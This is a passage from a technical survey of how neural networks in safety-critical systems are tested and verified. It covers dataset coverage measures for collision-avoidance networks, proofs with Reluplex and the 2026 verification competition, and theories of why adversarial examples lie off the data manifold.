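where P is the target share of a bin and Q its share of the data. D is zero when the two distributions agree. An empty bin would make it infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give empty bins a share of one in a million. That choice matters. If the target is 100 equal bins and seven of them are empty, D comes to about 0.58 even if the other 93 are perfectly even, and the researchers count anything from 0.5 upwards as a failure.

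The other measure is Cramér's V, given as √(χ²/n), which removes the effect of the sample size. In the example with deviations of 1 percent, V is 0.01 for both datasets. Values below 0.1 count as excellent, and values of 0.4 or more count as a failure. These thresholds and those for D are rules of thumb, since EASA sets none. The table shows results for VerticalCAS and HCAS, a companion system that advises left and right turns.

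| Parameter | System | Target | Bins filled | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | VerticalCAS | Bell curve | 89.65% | 1.038 | 0.168 |
| Own vertical speed | VerticalCAS | Bell curve | 64.35% | 1.551 | 0.236 |
| Time to closest approach | VerticalCAS | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Distance to intruder | HCAS | Uniform | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Bearing of intruder | HCAS | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.116 | 0.278 |
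| Relative heading | HCAS | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.160 | 0.556 |

The altitude data fill nearly nine tenths of the bins but don't match the target distribution. Most rows lie within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the target extends 2,800 feet above and below it. The mismatch is partly due to the choice of target. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster at small altitude differences, so a bell curve based on real traffic might have been narrower.

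D and V seem to give conflicting results for several parameters. Bearing, for example, fails on D but is only moderately off on V. The researchers attribute this to empty bins, which inflate D. But the reported values of V do not fit the paper's formula. For the time to closest approach, a V of 0.0013 with at most 1.97 million rows implies a χ² of no more than 3.3, and the chi-squared test would have accepted the data. The reported values would fit if the calculation also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, a step that appears in the paper's discussion but not in its formula. Without that division, V would be about ten times as large for parameters with 100 bins, and all four parameters that fail on D would also fail on V.

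Checking parameters one at a time also misses gaps in their combinations. In this study the data fill between 64 and 100 percent of the bins for each VerticalCAS parameter, but in the earlier study they reached only about 3 percent of the combinations. The declared domains also differ, with altitude differences up to 2,800 feet in one study and 1,500 feet in the other, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Coverage figures should therefore be reported with the declared ranges.

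### Drawing test cases by their probability

Completeness gives a rare combination the same weight as a common one. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that a learned system will always make some errors, so a test should measure how often it will fail in use. In his example, a classifier recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 percent accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on a randomly chosen German cat or dog is 90.7 percent. Both testers would have found this figure if they had weighted their results for cats and dogs by that ratio.

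A real ODD has too many combinations of properties for anyone to state the probability of each. In Wiesbrock's method, published in September 2026, the engineer instead lists what can occur in the domain and gives probabilities for each property separately, for example that 10 percent of railway lines are urban and 40 percent carry freight. Simple rules describe dependencies between properties, such as high-speed lines having gentler curves or snow occurring with cold weather. An algorithm computes a joint distribution that fits these statements, and the tester draws random test cases from it.

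If test cases are drawn at random, the tester can calculate how many are enough. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate of at most p₀, the true rate is half of that, and the tester accepts a 5 percent risk of error in either direction. By Wiesbrock's formula, about 3,130 test cases are enough for p₀ = 1 percent. The same formula gives about 32 million for another requirement he mentions, detecting 99.9999 percent of people on the tracks. Simulation is the only practical source of so many labelled cases, and its images have to resemble those of the real camera.

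Engineers can also reweight old test results to fit the new distribution, as in the example with cats and dogs. This gives representative statistics only if the old tests are complete, with every combination that matters occurring at least once, because no weight can make up for a missing result.

An average error rate can also hide a group for which the system does badly. In a hypothetical example from Wiesbrock, a detector may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, even though the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. The tester therefore has to check each such group separately, with cases drawn from the distribution within that group. Separate testing also suits rare but dangerous conditions, which random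 sampling would seldom produce.

There is little evidence for the method so far. Wiesbrock reports an exploratory use in a German railway project, with a rudimentary model that assumes many of the probabilities are uniform. The resulting failure rate is only as reliable as these assumptions.

### Other ways to measure coverage

Geometric measures are an alternative to bins, and Stefani and colleagues review a 2024 comparison of them by Hirschle and colleagues. Suppose a square with sides of length 1 represents two parameters, and the data contain examples only at its four corners. The convex hull of the examples is the whole square, so coverage is 100 percent even though the middle is empty, and adding examples inside the hull would not increase it. With bins of width 0.1, coverage is 4 percent because the examples occupy 4 of the 100 bins.

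A third measure draws a sphere around each example, here a disc, and adds up the area that the discs cover. With a radius of 0.05, the four discs cover about 3 percent of the square. With a radius of 0.8, they cover all of it and extend past its edges, so the score exceeds 100 percent. Hirschle and colleagues prefer to estimate density by replacing each example with a small smooth bump, adding up the bumps and looking for places where the sum is low. This method works better with many parameters and shows where data are missing, but someone still has to choose the width of the bumps.

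*Pairwise combinatorial coverage* reduces the number of cases needed by requiring only that every pair of values of any two parameters occur somewhere in the data. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA expects applicants to look at such pairs. The five VerticalCAS variables have 19,280 pairs of values, compared with 55 million full combinations. Each example contains ten pairs, so a test set could in principle cover them all with little more than 6,000 examples, the number of pairs of altitude and time.

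Pairwise coverage needs less data, but it can miss some failures that require three conditions at once. For example, an aircraft that is 500 feet below the intruder and climbs at 1,000 feet per minute reaches the intruder's altitude after 30 seconds. Whether that is dangerous depends on the time to closest approach. Pairwise data could contain every pair drawn from this relative altitude, this climb rate and a 30-second time to closest approach, without containing all three together.

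### What a filled bin leaves open

The altitude, speeds and time in VerticalCAS are the inputs of its networks, so a combination of bins is a small region of the input space. For a camera network, however, a combination such as "rain, dusk, one car 40 metres ahead" fits countless images with different cars, buildings, reflections and grain. The experiments with swapped backgrounds showed that such details can change the predicted label, so a network may be right on one image in a bin and wrong on another. EASA concedes that it is impossible to codify all the backgrounds an image can have. For such data it suggests, among other methods, a separate function that estimates how likely it is that a dataset comes from the intended domain. Developers can check without labels whether this function gives high values for data from the domain and low values for other data.

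Choosing the bin width requires judgement even when the parameters are the inputs. Halving the width for the three remaining VerticalCAS variables would increase the number of combinations from 192,000 to 1,536,000, and wider bins would raise the coverage without any new examples. Wiesbrock suggests dividing the domain until the failure rate is about the same throughout each part, but admits that this can hardly be done systematically.

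A filled bin shows only that someone ran a test there. In VerticalCAS, one bin spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, since the network may give the right advice for the tested example and the wrong advice elsewhere in the same bin. Establishing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in one bin is below 5 percent takes 59 random examples without a failure, or about 4.5 million examples for all 76,416 bins. Ruling out every error in a bin requires a mathematical proof. Researchers have proved some properties of ACAS Xu, a related family of small collision-avoidance networks.

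## Proving a property for every input in a region

A proof can cover every input in a region, including those that no test has tried. An engineer states a region X of inputs and a set P of acceptable outputs, and a program called a *verifier* tries to establish that

f(x) is in P for every x in X.

An input in X whose output is outside P is a *counterexample*, and one is enough to refute the claim. A trained network is a formula with known weights, so the claim is true or false regardless of how much data the network was trained on.

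A verifier is *sound* if it reports a proof only when the region contains no counterexample, and reports a counterexample only when that input violates the property. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always reports either a proof or a counterexample. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that samples the region and reports a proof when it finds no counterexample is unsound. In the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), an entry called SobolBox, which estimates the range of outputs by sampling and search, gave two wrong answers on one set of 21 problems.

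### Computing with ranges

A verifier can't run the network on infinitely many inputs, so it works with ranges of values. Take two ReLU units that receive the same input:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1.

The terms cancel, so the output is always 0. Interval bounds, the simplest method, can't show this because it treats the units separately. Each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so the difference could be anywhere from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. This range contains every true output, so the method is sound, but it is incomplete because it can't prove that the output stays below 0.5.

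Splitting the range at zero and keeping each unit's output as a formula in x removes the error. From 0 to 1, ReLU(x) equals x, so f(x) = x − x = 0. From −1 to 0, both units output 0, so f(x) is also 0. Splitting without the formulas would leave some error, because intervals alone would still give −1 to 1 for the right half, and cutting that half into ten pieces would only narrow the result to −0.1 to 0.1.

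Straight lines give a better bound than intervals without any split. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above (x + 1)/2 and never falls below x/2. Using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2,

and the same argument with the lines exchanged gives f(x) ≥ −1/2. The slope of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1, and a slope of 0 would have given an upper bound of 1. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, passes linear bounds like these through the network and adjusts them to make the final range as narrow as possible.

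### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers combine bounds with splitting, in a procedure called *branch and bound*:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the region. If they satisfy the property, the proof for this region is complete.
2. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two and repeat the procedure for each part.

A split can halve the range of one input, which works well for a network with five inputs. For images, verifiers usually split on a ReLU unit instead, treating the inputs that switch it on separately from those that leave it off. Once every unit in a part is fixed as on or off, the network is linear there, and standard methods find the exact range of its outputs. The procedure is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but 300 undecided units can produce up to 2^300 parts, or about 10^90.

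Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, but finding one, or ruling one out, is as hard as a large class of puzzles for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Their proof builds one of these puzzles out of ReLU units. Each variable in the puzzle is 0 or 1, and each clause requires at least one of three values q₁, q₂ and q₃ to be 1. The formula

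1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

gives 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up n clauses gives n only if all of them hold, so asking whether the network's output can reach n amounts to asking whether the puzzle has a solution. Extra units keep each input close to 0 or 1. This result concerns the worst case, and many networks in practice are much easier to verify.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

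*Verification of Machine Learning Programs* (Katz, 2018) describes ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

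The table's seven inputs were the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The engineers fixed the last two at a few values and made one network for each combination, which left five inputs per network. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

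Even a table that spans the whole operating range, about as dense a source of training data as a designer could hope for, contains only separate points. A network trained on it also produces advice for every input between them. Developers had tested an earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues consider such testing insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in a network.

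The Reluplex verifier extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. It represents each ReLU unit by two variables, its value before and after the ReLU, temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relation, and repairs the violations one by one. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, only after repairing that unit five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

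| Property | Networks | Result | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, undecided for 4 | 110, for the proofs |
| 2. Under similar conditions, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 |
| 3. and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear" | 42 each | Proved for all | 8 and 3.5 |
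| 5. With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | – |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 |
| 6., 9. and 10. The advice is consistent in three other regions | 1 each | Proved for all | 50, 28 and 5.5 |

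The violations of property 2 were acceptable because the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear" can score badly even when the intruder is far away. For property 8, the network's output differed from the table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

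Katz and colleagues also tested whether the advice stays the same when every input changes by at most δ. At one input point, Reluplex found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 and a proof for δ = 0.025. At another, it proved robustness in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and in four hours for δ = 0.1. A stronger property requires similar outputs for any two nearby inputs, wherever they lie. Checking it takes two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLU units, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

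Verifiers have become much faster since then. In the 2026 competition, three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the 116-second limit for each, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. They found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of the tools took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems, which apparently test property 1 on each network. Reluplex's 41 proofs of that property had taken an average of 2.7 hours each.

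### Why proofs for images cover small regions

Limits on five numbers are enough to describe "the intruder is close and directly ahead", but nobody can describe "the picture shows a cow" with limits on 150,528 pixel values. Verifiers of image networks therefore usually start from one test picture and prove that its label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than ε. The proof covers only pictures within that distance of the test picture. Increasing ε would cover more pictures, but it also leaves more units undecided, so the bounds get looser and the number of splits grows.

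One set of problems in the competition comes from six networks whose training was designed to make proofs easier. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives percentages of those images. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and ε | Network | Correct | Proved correct within ε | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
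| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 |

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the wide network appears less robust than the standard one, but the undecided images could reverse the order. The wide network's true figure is between 60.3 and 74.6 percent, and the standard network's is between 66.0 and 72.6 percent. Unlike randomized smoothing, which certifies a vote over noisy copies with high confidence, these proofs apply to the network itself and have no sampling error. But the proofs required networks that misclassify far more unmodified images than ordinary networks do.

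### Proofs for a range of angles or sizes

A tilt of 20 degrees turns many pixels from white to black, so the tilted picture lies far outside such a small region around the upright one. A verifier can still cover it by splitting the range of angles into short pieces. For each piece, it finds the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes and proves that the label is the same for every image between those limits. If this succeeds for all pieces, no angle in the range changes the label.

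Short pieces matter because separate ranges for each pixel ignore how the pixels' values change together. Suppose a black dot slides from one pixel to the next on a white background, with black as 1 and white as 0. When the dot has moved a fraction t of the way, the first pixel has the value 1 − t and the second has the value t. Each pixel ranges from 0 to 1 over the whole movement, so the verifier must also check images with no ink and images with twice the ink. If it cuts the movement into ten equal pieces, the total ink in each piece ranges only from 0.9 to 1.1. Bounding each pixel by straight lines in t would preserve the relation between the two values and allow longer pieces.

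This is manageable for an MNIST digit. The corner of the image lies about 19 pixels from the centre, so turning the image by 0.3 degrees moves the corner by 0.1 pixels. Covering all angles from −30 to 30 degrees takes 200 pieces of this size. With linear interpolation, no pixel varies by more than about 0.14 within a piece, or 0.07 from its value at the middle angle. Robust digit networks can withstand a change of 0.07, but this is more than twice the largest ε in the table for CIFAR-10, so photographs need shorter pieces.

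Changes of scale work the same way. Enlarging the digit by half a percent moves the corner by about 0.1 pixels, so sizes from 90 to 110 percent take about 40 pieces. Covering both ranges together takes 200 × 40 = 8,000 pieces, and adding horizontal and vertical shifts multiplies the number again.

Two sets of problems in the competition involve geometric changes. One of them, MetaRoom, consists of indoor scenes viewed by a camera that moves slightly, and each region includes the full range of values that every pixel takes during the movement. The best tools decided 99 of its 100 problems, proving the property in 93 and finding counterexamples in 6. But the movements are tiny, for example a rotation of 0.00025 degrees either way, so covering one degree would take 2,000 regions.

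The other set uses a second network to generate slanted versions of an MNIST digit, and the region limits the generator's inputs that control the slant. Six tools decided all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so they apply to real slanted digits only as far as the generator imitates them accurately.

### The 2026 competition

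The organizers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July 2026. Thirteen tools competed in the main track, which had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN won by deciding 3,164 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows a selection of its results.

| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
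|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
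| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The proportions also don't show how often proofs succeed on typical images, because for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the proposers had removed the images for which a simple method could already prove the property.

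The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 problems with no penalties. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A tool can avoid penalties and still be unsound, because the correct answer to most problems is unknown. The organizers usually detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The proposers of these problems had excluded every image for which they could find an adversarial perturbation, and they warn that the remaining problems may not reveal unsound tools. ACT received ten penalties on other problems, so its 77 additional proofs need independent confirmation. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

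Rounding is another source of error, because the mathematics assumes exact numbers but computers round them. Reluplex monitored the accumulated rounding error and reset its calculation when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee soundness. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Neuron coverage as a cheaper measure

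Software engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests run, and some testers apply the same idea to neural networks. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Measuring it takes only one run of the network per test input.

A test set can activate every unit in a network and still leave almost all inputs untested. The network max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂ − x₁, 0) has two units, and the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) activate one each. These two tests therefore reach 100 percent coverage but check only two points. In a larger network, an adversarial perturbation may produce an untested combination of values without activating any new unit.

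Experiments have found little connection between neuron coverage and robustness. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one standard robustness score (between −0.16 and −0.29) and no significant correlation with another measure. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) retrained person detectors on errors found by testing. Retraining improved robustness, but using coverage to guide the tests brought no significant further gain.

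### Choosing the region and the property

A valid proof can still be of little use if the engineer chose the wrong region or property. The earlier digit network was proved to keep its label for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. That region was too wide, because it included images that people read as a different digit. A property can also be too weak. Properties 3 and 4 of ACAS Xu only forbid advising "clear" when an intruder is ahead, so a network that always advised "strong left" would satisfy them.

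Engineers can also overlook a property. In 2026 the competition added 50 problems about whether ACAS Xu networks behave monotonically, which generally means that an output moves in only one direction as an input rises. Four of the five tools that took part found counterexamples to all 50. Whether these violations are dangerous depends on whether good advice has to be monotonic in those situations.

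Proofs about the networks' advice are not enough to show that the aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on sensor accuracy, how both aircraft move, and the sequence of advice as control passes from one of the 45 networks to another. Other researchers had already analysed the aircraft's motion to find regions in which a table-based version of the system avoids collisions. Katz and colleagues proposed combining that analysis with Reluplex to check whether following the networks' advice would also avoid collisions.

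## Weights that the training data leave undetermined

Many settings of a large network's weights give the same outputs on all the training examples. Some of these settings also give the same outputs on every other input, so the choice among them doesn't affect the network's predictions. Others give different outputs on inputs away from the training data, and an attacker can exploit that.

### Redundancy that does no harm

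In the two-layer network N(x) = u₁σ(w₁·x) + … + uₘσ(wₘ·x), where σ is the ReLU, exchanging two hidden units together with their output weights only changes the order of the terms in the sum. A network with 800 hidden units has about 10^1977 such orderings, all of which compute the same function.

Rescaling a unit makes no difference either. For any positive number c, σ(cz) = cσ(z), so

(u/c)σ(cw·x) = uσ(w·x).

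Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 therefore leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, including adversarial ones, so this rescaling neither helps nor hinders an attacker.

### An input that never varies

A linear model with three inputs shows the harmful kind of freedom. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and the sign gives the label. Suppose x₃ is 0 in every training example, like a corner pixel in MNIST. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so w₃ keeps its random starting value, say 0.5. If training brings w₁ to 1 and w₂ to −1, the input (1, 0, 0) gives an output of 1. The training outputs would be the same if w₃ were 0 or 100.

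An attacker can flip the label by lowering x₃ by slightly more than 2, but changing the first two inputs flips it at a distance of only 0.71. Suppose instead that the model has 100 unused inputs, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. The attacker can change each of them by just over 0.02, against the sign of its weight. The effects add up to just over 100 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1, which flips the label with a perturbation of length about 0.2.

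An input that is constant but not zero also leaves its weight undetermined if the model adds a constant b to its output. If x₃ is always 0.5 in the training data, w₃ and b affect the training outputs only through the sum 0.5w₃ + b. Raising w₃ by 2 and lowering b by 1 therefore leaves those outputs unchanged. Training does adjust w₃ in this case, but the data determine only the sum.

### Data in a flat subspace

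Melamed and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a two-layer ReLU network. The input has d values, and the data lie in a linear subspace P with d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ dimensions at right angles to P. Each of the m hidden units starts with independent random weights of variance 1/d. Each output weight is chosen at random to be 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed.

For a training example x, the output changes with the weights wᵢ of unit i at the rate

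uᵢσ′(wᵢ·x)x

where σ′ is 1 if the unit is active, meaning that its weighted sum is positive, and 0 if the sum is negative. This is a multiple of x, so each training step changes wᵢ by a combination of training examples, which lies in P. The part of wᵢ at right angles to P, written ŵᵢ, keeps its starting value however long training lasts. It has no effect on the training outputs, because ŵᵢ·x = 0 for every x in P.

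Off the subspace, these leftover parts do affect the output. At a point x₀ in P with k active units, the gradient of the output at right angles to P is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the active units. In each unused direction, this sum has k independent random terms of variance 1/(md). Adding up the variances over ℓ directions gives a squared length of about kℓ/(md). Training can't have picked active units whose terms cancel, because the ŵᵢ had no influence on training or on which units are active at x₀. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the length of this part of the gradient is at least

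√(kℓ/(2md)).

For MNIST, d is 784, and 153 directions account for 95 percent of the variance. If we treat the rest as unused, ℓ is 631. If half the units are active, k/m is 0.5 and the bound is about 0.45. The typical length is about 0.63, and the chance of a value below the bound is less than 1 in 10^17. The number of training images does not appear in the formula, so adding more images from the same subspace would not lower the bound.

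Because MNIST is only approximately flat, training still adjusts the weights in the other 631 directions, but much more weakly. The average variance per direction is about 78 times smaller there than in the first 153.

The argument about training steps also holds for the first layer of a deeper network if every unit has its own weight for every pixel. It does not apply directly to convolutional networks, which use the same weight at many positions. A weight that multiplies an empty corner at one position multiplies ink at another, so training does change it.

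### From a steep gradient to a wrong label

If the gradient stayed at 0.45, moving a distance of 2.2 off the subspace would bring an output of 1 down to zero. But the gradient changes whenever a neuron switches on or off, so a steep gradient alone doesn't prove that an adversarial perturbation exists. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct such a perturbation.

For an input with a positive output, the move is the sum of the leftover parts ŵᵢ of all units with negative output weights, minus the sum of those of all units with positive ones, multiplied by a suitable number. Before this scaling, a unit's own leftover part contributes about ℓ/d to the change in its weighted sum, while the other units' parts contribute a random total of about √(ℓm)/d. If ℓ is large enough compared with m, the unit's own contribution is larger. The move then raises the weighted sum of every unit with a negative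 output weight and does not raise that of any unit with a positive one, so the output falls below zero.

The leftover parts don't depend on the input, so an attacker can use the same direction, forwards or backwards, for every input in P and only has to adjust the length.

The proof requires

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²d).

With ℓ = 631 and d = 784, this condition allows only three hidden units, because three units require 567 unused directions and four require 906. The 800-unit network would require more than 500,000 unused directions, over three times the number of values in a colour photograph 224 pixels square. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a technical limitation of their proof.

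The guaranteed length is also too loose to be useful at this size. The theorem bounds it by

8√2 × N(x₀) × (m/k′) × √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the predicted label. With an output of 1 and one such unit among three, this comes to about 38. Turning an all-white MNIST image completely black has a length of only 28. The theorem describes what happens when the number of dimensions is very large, so it does not establish how fragile a typical MNIST network is.

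Small experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond the proof's assumptions. Melamed and colleagues placed seven training points on a line in a plane and trained every layer of a network with 100 hidden units. The boundary between the labels passed close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. A five-layer network behaved the same way.

### Whether the effect survives long training

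Haldar and colleagues object that these leftover weights stop mattering if training runs to convergence. They rely on a 2020 theorem by Lyu and Li for networks trained with losses such as the logistic loss. Once the loss is low enough, the weights grow without limit while their direction settles. In the limiting direction, each hidden unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. If the data lie in P, so does this sum, and the share of the weights perpendicular to P shrinks to zero.

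This can happen even if the leftover weights never change, as the linear model with one unused input shows. Suppose longer training increases the first two weights from 1 and −1 to 10 and −10. The third weight is still 0.5, but its share of the weight vector's length has fallen from 33 to 3.5 percent. The input (1, 0, 0) now gives an output of 10, so an attacker who changes only x₃ has to change it by more than 20, rather than more than 2. The shortest attack through the first two inputs still has a length of 0.71.

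In practice, training usually stops long before this limit. With the logistic loss, the steps shrink roughly in proportion to e^(−output), so in a linear model, reaching an output of 10 takes about 150 (e⁵) times as many steps as reaching 5. Haldar and colleagues accept that the leftover weights still matter after finite training, but deny that they are the main reason for off-manifold attacks.

Convergence doesn't guarantee robustness either. According to Melamed and colleagues, Vardi and others proved in 2022 that very long training produces fragile two-layer networks if the training points are few and nearly at right angles to one another. That result doesn't depend on weights that the data leave undetermined.

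### Volatile biases and the dimension gap

Haldar and colleagues propose another cause, which remains after training converges. In their model, the data form clusters, each with one label. Images vary in the same few directions within every cluster, but each cluster also has its own small random shift, spread over all the pixels. The *dimension gap* g is the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension.

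Once training converges, the part of a unit's weights that lies off the manifold is mainly a weighted sum of these cluster shifts. It adds nearly the same amount to the unit's weighted sum of inputs for every image in a cluster, as a constant bias would. Haldar and colleagues call such parts "volatile biases" because they are unrelated to the image's content and an attacker can easily change their effect.

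In the linear model, this would be like having x₃ = 0.1 for every positive example and −0.1 for every negative one. Training would make w₃ positive because x₃ predicts the label. An attacker could then push x₃ the other way. The data determine this weight, so training for longer would not remove the weakness.

The theorem assumes that training has converged, that the cluster centres are nearly at right angles, and that the noise is small. Under these assumptions, the network labels new examples from the clusters correctly with high probability, but small perturbations can still change its answers. One off-manifold perturbation that changes the label points in the direction of the sum of the positive clusters' shifts minus the sum of the negative clusters' shifts, with its sign chosen to oppose the label.

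The theorem also gives upper limits on the sizes of these perturbations. If the shifts keep the same total length while the number of pixels grows, the limit on the largest pixel change falls roughly in proportion to √(log(2g)/g). Raising the gap g from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers this limit about eightfold. The limit on the Euclidean length levels off above zero, because the perturbation is spread over more pixels.

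To test the theory, Haldar and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial examples with an intrinsic dimension of 100 and embedded them in spaces of increasing ambient dimension. They measured how strong an attack had to be to reduce a network's accuracy to 10 percent. As the ambient dimension grew, weaker off-manifold attacks were enough, and unrestricted attacks lay less and less on the manifold. With the ambient dimension fixed at 2,000, raising the intrinsic dimension made the network more robust.

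Starting from much smaller random weights and penalizing large weights each improved robustness only slightly in these simulations. This supports the claim that the random starting weights were not the main cause of the poor robustness there. It doesn't refute the theorem for flat subspaces, because that theorem doesn't cover data with the cluster shifts that Haldar and colleagues used.

Tests on images gave similar results. The researchers added plain grey borders of different widths to MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide increases the number of pixels from 784 to 1,156 without adding any information. Convolutional networks became easier to attack as the border widened. This is partly expected when the attacker has a fixed limit per pixel, since more pixels allow a larger total change. But it also happened when the limit was on the Euclidean size of the whole change, which is a fairer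 comparison.

Haldar and colleagues also trained ResNet18 networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs scaled to 64, 128 or 320 pixels square. The largest images have 25 times as many values as the smallest, but one estimate of their intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. The networks reached about 99 percent accuracy at each size but were more vulnerable at higher resolutions. The wider gap between the number of values and the intrinsic dimension may not be the only reason, because a filter of fixed size also covers a smaller part of the object in a larger image.

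### The dimpled manifold account

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, describes how training might place the boundary between two labels close to the data. In the researchers' simulation, the data manifold is a flat horizontal sheet inside a cube, with red and blue training points scattered over it. The trained network's boundary ran almost parallel to the sheet, dipping just below the red points and rising just above the blue ones. One might have expected it to separate the colours with vertical walls through the sheet.

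In this account, training has two phases. In a fast *clinging* phase, the boundary moves from its random starting position towards the sheet. In a slower *dimpling* phase, it bends around the training points until each is on the correct side. Training tests the network only on points in the sheet, so the network can use height to separate the colours. If its output changes steeply with height, shallow dimples are enough to fit the labels, but a short vertical move then crosses the boundary.

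This would also explain why perturbations that make a network classify a cat as guacamole don't look like guacamole. They point away from the manifold instead of towards pictures of guacamole, and they spread over many pixels, so they resemble faint noise.

The account and the flat-subspace theorem explain the steep off-manifold gradient differently. In the theorem, the gradient comes from random starting weights that training cannot change. The sheet in the simulation lies at a height of 0.5, so the third input is a nonzero constant and training can adjust its weights, as in the earlier example with a bias.

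Shamir and colleagues tested the two phases by training a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. The average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly during the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the two-phase account, but the distance was already small at the start, and one cannot tell from distances alone whether the boundary runs parallel to the manifold.

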